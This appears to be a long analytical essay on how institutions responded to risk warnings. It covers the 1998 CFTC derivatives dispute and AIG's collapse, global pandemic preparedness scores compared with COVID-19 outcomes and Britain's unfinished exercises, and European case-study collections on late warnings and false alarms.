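In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the small US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether the fast-growing market in over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules. More powerful regulators persuaded Congress to stop her from acting on the answers. Ten years later, contracts traded in that market nearly destroyed AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, and many people therefore remember Born as someone who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. That overstates what her questions anticipated, but the reaction to them shows how institutions can treat a risk that none of them fully oversees.

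### How a default spreads

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. In a swap, two parties agree to make regular payments to each other for a set period. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 6% a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate rises to 8%, the bank owes the company the difference, $200,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. Traders call the $10 million the notional amount. It never changes hands, so notional totals greatly overstate the sums at risk.

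Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that either will default. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts that the parties can tailor to their needs, but each has to trust the other to pay.

Suppose dealer C owes dealer B $100 million on a swap, and B owes dealer A $100 million on a matching one. B looks safe because its gains and losses cancel out. Then C fails and pays only 30 cents on the dollar. B receives $30 million but still owes $100 million. If B has $40 million of capital, it can pay A only $70 million, so B fails too and A loses $30 million. A never dealt with C and may not have known that C existed. B could have protected itself by demanding collateral from C as the debt grew, although such demands can also bankrupt a firm that is short of cash.

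### The warning of 1994

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, warned that a chain of failures among derivatives dealers could threaten the whole financial system (GAO 1994). The 15 major American dealers had extensive ties to one another, so if one suddenly failed or stopped trading, others might follow, and taxpayers might have to pay for a bailout. The known exposure was modest. If their counterparties defaulted, 14 large firms stood to lose at most $114 billion, or 1.8% of the notional amount of their contracts. But how closely regulators supervised a dealer depended on who owned it.

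| Type of dealer | Federal examinations | Required capital | Growth in derivatives, 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | At least yearly | Yes | 41% |
| Affiliates of securities firms | None | None | 77% |
| Affiliates of insurance companies | None | None | 100% |

Of the three insurers among the 15 dealers, the largest was American International Group (AIG), with derivatives of $198 billion in notional terms.

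GAO urged Congress to put every major dealer under federal supervision. Its head, Bowsher (1994), told a House subcommittee in *Financial Derivatives* that a "patchwork quilt" of agencies could no longer regulate banking, securities, futures and insurance as separate industries. Representative Edward Markey spoke of a "regulatory black hole", but all the Republicans and two of the Democrats at the hearing opposed legislation or doubted the need for it, according to American Banker's *Markey and Dingell Will Draft Derivatives Bill in Wake of GAO Report*. A federal regulator quoted in American Banker's *GAO's Calls for Federal Regulation of Derivatives Are Unfounded* argued that securities firms and insurers did not need bank-style supervision because they had "no safety net". GAO had already answered that it expected the government to step in during a severe crisis, whether or not it had promised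 to.

Congress did not adopt the main recommendation. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a web page that tracks what became of the proposals, explains that voluntary action by six large securities dealers, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. None of the six was an insurer. Regulators also declined to build a central database of how much the dealers owed one another, saying they shared information informally when needed.

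### The dispute of 1998

Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversaw futures (standardised contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). The law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. In 1993, before Born became chair, the CFTC exempted swaps from this rule under certain conditions. For example, the parties had to be large or sophisticated, and the terms could not be standardised.

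By the middle of 1997, the three most common kinds of swap and option had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, more than two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Some swaps had become highly standardised. Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after losses on derivatives, and Procter & Gamble had accused its dealer of fraud. But GAO's *OTC Derivatives*, published in 1997, reported that most users were generally satisfied with how dealers treated them.

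On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which is a document that asks for comments before an agency decides whether to propose rules. It contained 75 questions. Thirteen concerned sales practices and eight concerned clearing houses for swaps, which the 1993 exemption did not allow. Only three concerned capital, and the CFTC suggested that capital requirements for dealers "may be unnecessary". The CFTC was open to loosening its rules as well as tightening them. Existing exemptions would stay in force, and any new restrictions would apply only to contracts made later.

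Born's fellow regulators had tried to talk her out of it in April, at a meeting of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together the heads of the main agencies. Many years later, the Clinton Presidential Library released an attendee's handwritten notes from the meeting. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes them at length, with the caution that nobody knows who wrote them or whether the wording is exact.

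According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified". He warned that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that her agency had no jurisdiction. He did not disagree with the substance of what she was doing but thought there was a "better way to proceed". Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London. Born thought Rubin was asking her agency not to uphold the law.

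Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, responded on the day of the release with a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and feared its action would cast doubt on existing contracts. They agreed the release raised important issues, but wanted all the regulators to deal with them together, through Congress.

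Two earlier letters undercut that position. Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, quoted both to the House banking committee in July. In 1994 the Working Group had assured Congress that the CFTC could always add conditions to its exemptions if the market needed them. In March 1998, Rubin had turned down GAO's proposal for a joint study of sales practices, writing that each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role". When the CFTC moved to study the market on its own two months later, Rubin objected and joined other regulators in trying to stop it.

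### The case against asking

The objectors' legal worry was serious. If a swap counted as a future and fell outside the exemption, it was illegal, and whoever was losing money on it might refuse to pay. The CFTC could give the losing party an argument for refusing merely by pointing out that some swaps were now standardised. Born herself testified that some contracts outside the exemption would violate the law. The OCC, which regulates national banks, told Congress that the release "invites uncertainty" about the legal status of some transactions (OCC 1998).

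By late July, however, Born's staff had looked for signs of disruption in the market and found none. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, had also seen a weakness in the Treasury's case. She wrote in an internal email that, by this reasoning, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

At the same July hearing, Greenspan argued for leaving the market alone (*The regulation of OTC derivatives*, 1998). He said that Congress had written the futures law mainly to stop speculators from cornering the grain supply, and that nobody could corner the supply of dollars or government bonds. He also argued that banks and large companies could judge for themselves whether a dealer was sound, and that a dealer that lost its reputation would lose its business. But he acknowledged that no widespread fall in prices had tested these firms' risk management since 1994, and said he had "no doubt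 derivatives losses will mushroom" in the next downturn. On the day of the concept release, he had said that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested".

Greenspan's uncertainty was a good reason to collect more information, yet he supported a legal halt to new rules from the agency that was trying to collect it.

Born later suggested that some of her opponents believed in free markets as a matter of doctrine, while others wanted to please the big banks. The second motive would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Rubin had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs and went on to earn more than $115 million at Citigroup. That gives grounds for suspicion, but the notes also record practical fears that he could have held sincerely, and Greenspan's distrust of regulation can be explained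 without a financial motive.

### From Long-Term Capital Management to AIG

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, came close to collapse in September 1998, within two months of the hearing. It had built up derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, according to *Foreword* (Born, 2011). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared for the financial system and persuaded fourteen of the fund's counterparties to put in about $3.6 billion. These private firms were some of the most sophisticated in the world, and although they paid for the rescue themselves, they had let a single client build up positions large enough to endanger them all.

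Congress nevertheless sided with the objectors. In October it barred the CFTC from making new rules on over-the-counter derivatives for six months so that the Working Group could study them. Rubin had told Congress in March that the group had "no independent budget". While the group was drafting its report on the hedge fund, the White House economist Douglas Elmendorf proposed blaming financial innovation for outpacing the rules. He called this "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly in the past", though he was not sure how much it explained.

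In November 1999, after Born had left office, the group recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, which also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to swaps. The act settled the legal doubts and allowed clearing houses for swaps, both real improvements, but did not require anyone to use one. The notional value of the over-the-counter market grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008.

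AIG specialised in credit default swaps, in which one party collects regular payments and promises to compensate the other if a borrower defaults. These swaps worked much like insurance, except that sellers did not have to keep the reserves required of insurers. AIG sold this protection on $79 billion of securities backed by risky mortgages. It neither hedged the risk nor set money aside, because it believed it would never have to pay.

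When the securities lost value, AIG's customers demanded collateral that it could not supply. The government rescued AIG in September 2008 and eventually committed more than $180 billion, because it feared that AIG's failure would cause losses throughout the financial system. GAO had predicted that the government would rescue a dealer without a safety net, and had named AIG as one of the dealers.

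### What the inquiries found

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011. The six members chosen by Democrats, including Born, endorsed the report, and the four chosen by Republicans dissented.

Born summarises the majority's findings on derivatives. Credit default swaps reassured investors who might otherwise have avoided mortgage securities, and so fed the housing bubble. Dealers also used the swaps to create more bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. Once the panic began, nobody could see who owed what to whom, so firms feared dealing with one another. The majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

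The majority also blamed regulators for doing too little when they had all the authority they needed. Since 1994 the Federal Reserve had been able to set standards for mortgages from every lender in the country. It heard repeated warnings about reckless lending but did little. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told the inquiry that this was the Fed's most severe failure in the crisis.

Three of the dissenters gave derivatives a smaller role in the crisis. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) and two colleagues rejected as "too simplistic" both the idea that too little regulation had caused the crisis and the idea that too much had. Their ten essential causes included the credit bubble, bad mortgages and firms with too little capital, but not the deregulation of derivatives. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and argued that AIG was the only company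 known to have failed because of credit default swaps. The vote is weak evidence of who was right, because the members split by party and Born was in effect judging her own case.

Two other investigations examined why well-informed people had missed the danger. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund's own evaluation office reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007, using internal documents and interviews. The IMF did not regulate banks, but it was supposed to warn governments about threats to stability. The evaluators found that the Fund had praised financial innovation and light regulation in the United States and Britain while the risks grew. They blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to suffer a major crisis. Some economists had been reluctant to contradict their superiors or powerful member governments.

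The sociologist Neil Fligstein and two colleagues (2017) studied transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. They combined close reading with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. Committee members discussed house prices and finance but rarely connected failing mortgages with the securities built on them and the danger to the wider economy. Fligstein and his colleagues attributed this to the members' training in macroeconomics, which at the time paid little attention to such links, and to a habit of explaining away bad news. The study covers only one committee, and the Fed's bank supervisors met elsewhere. It also cannot establish that officials would have acted sooner if they had talked differently.

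### How much of the story survives

The record gives little support to the popular account that Born saw the crisis coming and could have prevented it. None of the CFTC's 75 questions mentioned mortgages or credit default swaps. By industry estimates, credit derivatives totaled a few hundred billion dollars in 1998, under 1% of the over-the-counter market. Greenspan mentioned them that July among "a few, albeit growing" types of contract. By the end of 2007, credit default swaps had reached about $58 trillion.

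Interest-rate and currency swaps made up most of the market in 1998, and they did little harm ten years later. Kohlhagen (2010), a former derivatives executive, told the inquiry that interest-rate derivatives had no material effect on the crisis. He was defending his old trade, but even the majority's case rested mainly on credit default swaps. The credit default swaps linked to the investment bank Lehman Brothers caused less trouble than many had feared. When dealers settled them a few weeks after Lehman failed in September 2008, only about $5.2 billion changed hands. But the government had already rescued AIG by then, so nobody knows what would have happened without the rescue.

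A lack of regulators also doesn't fully explain AIG's troubles. Its life insurers, which state officials supervised, lost about $20 billion after lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage assets. By then AIG also had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a savings bank, but the agency failed to grasp the danger in time. GAO's 1994 proposal would have addressed AIG's swaps more directly than anything in Born's release, but AIG's experience suggests that a weak supervisor might have made little difference.

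The CFTC was unlikely to have prevented AIG's losses, though each step required was possible. It would have had to turn its questions into proposals, overcome the objections of three stronger agencies and win a legal argument over whether it had jurisdiction over credit default swaps. It would then have needed strict capital or collateral rules in place before AIG sold most of its mortgage protection in the mid-2000s.

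The information part of the story holds up much better. Regulators rejected a central data store, then a joint study, and finally one agency's attempt to ask questions. In 2008, officials and bankers urgently needed to know which firms would suffer if AIG failed, but they had no clear picture. Better records could have revealed AIG's position while there was still time to reduce it, and made the panic less severe, though they would not have made the mortgages sound.

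The risk that GAO described was therefore real, and institutions failed to act on it in time, which makes this a false negative. The derivatives market was only partly to blame for the crisis as a whole. The Fed also failed to use the powers it had over mortgages, which is a different kind of failure from leaving AIG's derivatives dealer without a federal supervisor. That difference matters to anyone who uses 2008 as an analogy for AI, as the researcher Jonah Sinick has done.

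### Deference in May 1998

Someone with no background in finance had good reason to side with Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt against new CFTC rules. They were among the most respected financial officials in the world, and Born ran a much smaller agency. Other governments took the same view. Gensler (2010), a later chairman of the CFTC, told the inquiry that he knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly thirty years.

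But the three officials wrote in their joint statement about jurisdiction and the legal status of contracts, and did not claim that anyone was managing the risk of a chain of failures. An outsider who took their statement as reassurance about the financial system would have made the same mistake as Cummings in 2020, when he accepted an answer to one question as an answer to several.

In 1994, GAO had published its findings about unsupervised dealers in a table that readers could understand without any knowledge of finance. Its 1996 follow-up, *Financial Derivatives*, reported that many of GAO's concerns remained valid and that regulators and others had yet to carry out several of its recommendations. In May 1998, it was reasonable to trust the experts' judgment that the CFTC's rules were the wrong remedy, but it was not reasonable to assume that someone was supervising AIG.

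Members of Congress could have acted on this knowledge, even though most citizens could not. They could have protected existing contracts and still learned about the market by passing a short law that confirmed the contracts were valid and let the CFTC continue its inquiry.

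## Pandemic preparedness: ratings tested against COVID-19

On 24 October 2019, researchers published scores for how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The first cases of COVID-19 came to light in Wuhan about two months later, and the pandemic went on to cause roughly 22 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times). Investigators usually grade institutions after a disaster, when everyone knows which ones failed. Nobody could have adjusted the 2019 scores to fit the outcome, so they offer a rare check on whether institutions that look competent on paper perform well in an emergency.

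### How the index worked

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit) and the Economist Intelligence Unit created the Global Health Security Index. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries guided the design, and 110 researchers spent a year gathering and checking answers to 140 questions about each country. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The researchers used only published information, which governments had a chance to check.

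The average country scored 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The United States scored 98.2 for detecting outbreaks, and Britain had the highest score in the world, 91.9, for responding to them.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's press release, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), presented these rankings as a warning. Fewer than 5% of countries reached the top tier for rapid response, and the average score for health systems was only 26.4. Britain could rank second in the world and still be badly prepared, because a rank only compares countries with one another.

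### Scores and deaths

In the first months of the pandemic, the scores looked worse than useless.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |
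| Slovakia | 52 | 47.9 | 5 |

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, testing and recoveries, with equal weight for each measure. Countries with better scores on the index tended to do worse (a rank correlation of −0.41), with Britain second from last and the Netherlands last. But the recovery rates used in the ranking ran from under 1% in Britain to an impossible 124% in New Zealand, so they probably reflect differences in record-keeping more than differences in how patients fared.

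Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that, by 19 October 2020, countries with higher scores still tended to report higher death rates (r = 0.35, or about 12% of the variation between countries). They proposed ten explanations, including political leadership, inequality and the availability of sick pay. They also pointed out that countries don't always use the capacities they have. The United States had scored well for training epidemiologists, but politicians prevented its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from applying what those epidemiologists knew.

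Some of the reversed link between scores and deaths came from how countries count deaths. Countries with good laboratories and death registers find more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they also tend to have high scores. A postmortem study in Zambia suggested that the true toll there was ten times the reported one. High-scoring countries are also richer and have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for death from COVID-19.

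Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. They then worked out how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate, and divided the first number by the second:

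mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

Suppose a country, given its mix of ages, would have had 10,000 deaths at American rates. If it had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.5.

Before the adjustment for age, scores had almost no relationship with excess deaths (r = 0.11). Afterwards, higher scores were associated with lower mortality (r = −0.39). When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79. This is a fairly large effect, but some countries differed widely from the pattern. New Zealand had one of the lowest ratios of all, although it scored 24 points below Britain, a gap that would predict a ratio about 1.0 higher in an otherwise similar country. The United States, still ranked first on the index, was 41st of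 the 57 high-income countries.

The main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, compiled during the pandemic, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results. A more serious problem appeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to other estimates of excess deaths.

| Source of the death estimates | Change in mortality ratio for each five points on the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
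| World Health Organization | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The dispute therefore depends on how uncounted deaths are estimated. In countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the institute's figures because the other two sets appear to rely more on official counts, which are least reliable in those countries. But all three groups use statistical models to fill gaps in the counts. If a group estimates deaths partly from poverty or weak health care, its figures will tend to agree with an index that measures some of the same things. Several members of Ledesma's team worked for organisations that had created or funded the index, although they declared no competing interests.

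The corrected studies remove most of the reason to think that prepared countries did worse, but they have not established that high scores saved lives. The evidence is more consistent for the index's "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness and was the only category linked to lower mortality under all three sets of estimates.

### A checklist or a forecast?

Some researchers think the index should never have been tested this way. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues, including several of the index's creators, compare it to an inspection of a building's fire alarms. An inspector can check that the alarms work but cannot tell whether people will leave when they hear them.

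Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that a single death total doesn't show changes over time, since a country might do badly in the first wave and well with vaccines. It also leaves out the social and economic harm of keeping deaths down. They also argue that besides capacity, a country needs leaders who will use it and a public that trusts them, and that governments cannot hold one another to account for good leadership. In their view, an index serves its purpose if it helps countries find gaps to fill.

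This is a good defence of the index as a checklist, but it doesn't help someone who needs to forecast whether a government will cope. The same limit applies to the scorecards that now grade AI companies on safety.

Stoto and colleagues also rely on Ledesma's result for the risk environment, but they wrongly describe it as controlling for the index's other categories. Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately, so their study cannot show how much difference good government makes beyond laboratories and plans. Rose and colleagues put many factors into one model and found fewer excess deaths in countries with less perceived corruption and more social cohesion. But in the same model, a better score for political and security risk was associated with more deaths, which suggests that the model could not cleanly separate the effects of overlapping factors.

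Geography also mattered. Five hundred days after their first case, island nations had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries with similar characteristics. New Zealand made use of this advantage. Rose and colleagues cite media reports that its government chose a strategy that would avoid straining the weaknesses the index had identified. A country has a strong reason to close its borders early if it knows its hospitals could not cope with a large outbreak.

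### Britain's unfinished exercises

The index's researchers could read Britain's published plans but not what officials had learned from rehearsing them. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) traces two of these rehearsals from internal records.

In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions but never did. Officials partly carried out some of them, but did not complete the briefing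 or the work on quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would kill at least 200,000. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 lessons.

A committee of ministers chaired by Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, but that conclusion does not appear in its records. The committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the follow-up work and never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. By August 2017 a senior official was warning that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown,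 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and learned about Cygnus and the board. He told the inquiry he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". Even inside government, Hancock deferred by default, taking the board's existence as evidence that it was doing its work, much as manufacturers had pointed to dust controls in asbestos factories.

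Officials had a reason for the delay. From 2018 they moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, because a no-deal exit had a fixed date and could have disrupted supplies of medicine. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that this work left the country "match fit" for COVID-19 because it added about 15,000 staff and improved understanding of supply chains. Some of this probably did help. But the board's programme was already behind schedule before Yellowhammer grew, and Hallett found that it would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

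Even completing the list would have left a large gap in Britain's preparation. Alice dealt with 50 cases, and Cygnus began when influenza was already widespread. No British exercise rehearsed the stage in between, when a government might still stop a new disease through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The index had ranked Britain sixth in the world for detection, but Public Health England, the agency responsible for detecting outbreaks, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, testified that it had never planned to carry out mass testing.

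Hallett was judging after a catastrophe, and she agreed with her experts that no country should be expected to be fully ready for an unknown virus on this scale. It is also unclear how unusual an unfinished list of 14 lessons is, because nobody has compared it with the lists of countries that coped well. South Korea offers only a partial comparison, because it had lived through the MERS outbreak that British officials discussed at Exercise Alice. It learned from that outbreak and built up a network of public and private laboratories, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated its first COVID-19 cases. Rose and colleagues found that, across many countries, experience of MERS or the related disease SARS was associated with fewer excess deaths for most of the first year.

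The same study gives a reason to be careful about counting exercises as preparation. Countries that scored higher for rehearsing their plans had slightly more excess deaths after 100 days, while Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link in either direction. Rehearsals are unlikely to cause deaths, but an index that gives credit for holding them does not measure whether anyone acted on the results.

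### The American test kits

The American failure of February 2020 was different, because the CDC did have excellent laboratories. It designed a test within weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Many of those laboratories then got positive signals from samples that contained no virus. The CDC later found that one component of the kit had been contaminated and another had a design flaw. In 2023 the inspector general of the US health department blamed weak internal controls at the agency.

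A faulty batch might not have mattered much if other laboratories had been free to use their own tests. But once the government had declared an emergency, hospitals and universities needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to use theirs, and the agency did not relax that requirement until 29 February. By then the CDC had reported testing only a few hundred people in the United States, while South Korea had tested tens of thousands. Maizland (2020), in *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*, compared the country's score of 98.2 for detection with its struggle to develop and distribute tests.

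The score accurately reflected the quality of American laboratories and the skill of the epidemiologists, but not how much depended on a single agency's test or how slowly the rules would let anyone else provide one. Emergency rules on testing exist for a good reason, since a bad test can do harm, but in February 2020 they kept unapproved tests out of use while the approved one did not work.

### What experts expected

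People who trusted officials in early 2020 were also relying on experts to judge the size of the danger. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other adults to make four numerical predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Each prediction was a range that the participant thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so people who judged their own uncertainty well would have been right on about three of the four. The experts were right on an average of 1.8, and they badly underestimated how far the pandemic would go. The other adults did worse, including those who were best with numbers.

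Pooling forecasts seems to have helped. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich collected weekly predictions from infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020. In March and April the combined forecast was 150,000 to 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year, although the modellers considered nearly a million plausible. The actual number was about 350,000, which was above their central estimate but would not have surprised someone who had planned for the whole range.

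These results support relying on experts rather than non-experts to estimate the size of a hazard, but with wider margins of error than the experts give. They don't show whether governments were ready, because neither survey included that question.

British scientific advisers had limited room to volunteer their doubts. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that ministers and officials filled the group's agenda, leaving little time to consider the unexpected. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said he could not have overruled the scientists but should have wondered whether they had "asked the right questions", something he thought perhaps only an amateur could do.

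### Preparedness by 2026

The main international response to these failures is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It commits countries to strengthen prevention and surveillance and to share vaccines, tests and treatments more fairly, but it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. Negotiators left one of the hardest subjects to a separate annex, which would set out how countries share samples of dangerous germs and the products developed from them. Countries could not sign the agreement until the assembly adopted the annex, and the agreement would take effect only after 60 countries ratified it. The United States, which had the highest score in both editions of the index, took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

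Even if it took effect, the agreement would be weaker than the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. A government can still expect to avoid some economic damage by hiding an outbreak. In early 2020, local officials in Wuhan withheld information and silenced doctors. Hallett found that countries still have little incentive to report an outbreak promptly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry finished its public hearings in March 2026. Hallett had recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held one, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. She also asked governments to publish the findings of every exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. Those deadlines matter more than the exercise because they would let outsiders see the findings and the planned response, which they could not do after Cygnus. She criticised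 the government's 2023 biological security strategy for setting no deadlines, so the public could not tell whether it was failing.

### Deference in October 2019 and in January 2020

In October 2019 an outsider had good grounds for thinking that Britain and the United States were better prepared for a pandemic than most countries, but not that either was ready. The people who produced the rankings said that no country was ready, and Britain's published strategy was eight years old and dealt only with influenza. A coronavirus pandemic was already conceivable, since SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous twenty years.

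The public could not see the most damaging evidence, because officials had not published the findings of Alice or Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have to carry out much of any plan, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. It did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place. A citizen who trusted the government in October 2019 was therefore mistaken but not careless. Ministers did not have that excuse, because anyone in the Cabinet who asked when the readiness board had last met would have learned that it had not met for eleven months.

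By 30 January 2020 the case for deference was much weaker. China had locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, a week earlier, and the WHO declared an international emergency that day. Britain's chief medical officers raised the official risk level the same day, but only from low to moderate. An outsider could still reasonably accept their judgment of the virus, with a wide margin for error. But the news from China made the state of Britain's preparations an urgent question, and nothing had happened since October to improve them. The readiness board had finally met again on 23 January, two days before Hancock assured Cummings that the country had "full plans".

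Governments can also overreact, as American officials did in 1976 when they began a campaign to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Closing the borders in January 2020 would have risked a similar overreaction, but asking for the report on Cygnus carried no such risk.

Trust in American testing was more reasonable on the same date, because the CDC had a strong record and nobody outside it could have known that a component would become contaminated. That trust stopped being reasonable about two weeks later, on 12 February, when the agency announced that some of its kits were not working. Anyone who still assumed that the United States could track the virus was ignoring the agency's own account.

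## Counts across many warnings

Several researchers have studied longer lists of warnings to see how often institutions cope with emerging risks, which five well-known cases cannot show. Their results differ mainly because they built their lists differently.

### The European collections

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, which gathers environmental information for the European Union, published 14 case studies of hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what resulted from their action or inaction, and what lessons followed. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they also asked the authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", not with hindsight. The editors wrote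 in the agency's *Twelve late lessons* that effective action came years or decades after the warning in many cases, and more than a century after it in some.

The second volume, from 2013, has 20 more case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The editor chose the topics with help from colleagues, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health researchers that Irving Selikoff helped found. The agency approached only authors who had already studied their case extensively. Some, such as Joseph Farman, who wrote the 2001 chapter on the ozone layer, had taken part in the events.

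These authors knew their subjects well, but nobody drew the cases at random or started from a full list of the warnings in a given period. The European Environment Agency describes the project as illustrating "how damaging and costly" it can be to misuse or neglect the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may restrict a suspected hazard before scientists have proved it harmful. Cases chosen to illustrate failure cannot show how common failure is. Suppose, to simplify, that all 34 case studies in the two volumes describe failures. Governments would then have failed on 68% of serious warnings if they faced 50 over the same period, but on about 3% if they faced 1,000, and the case studies cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

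Even the number of failures depends on how the scorer treats delay. The agency's 2013 volume describes all the 2001 cases, including CFCs, as false negatives. An author who judged the response to CFCs only from 1987 onward, instead of from 1974, would count it as a success.

### The search for false alarms

For the 2001 volume, the editors also looked for false positives and invited industry to suggest some, but found none they thought strong enough to include. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched much more widely in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Two of them described the work again in a chapter of the 2013 volume.

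A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had suspected a risk and imposed measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. A decision to do more research did not count as a measure, nor did a company's decision to withdraw a product because customers were frightened.

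For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, journals and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, mostly in a few books, several of which were by critics of regulation. They then compared each allegation with reviews by international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

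| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, when critics left out radioactive waste |
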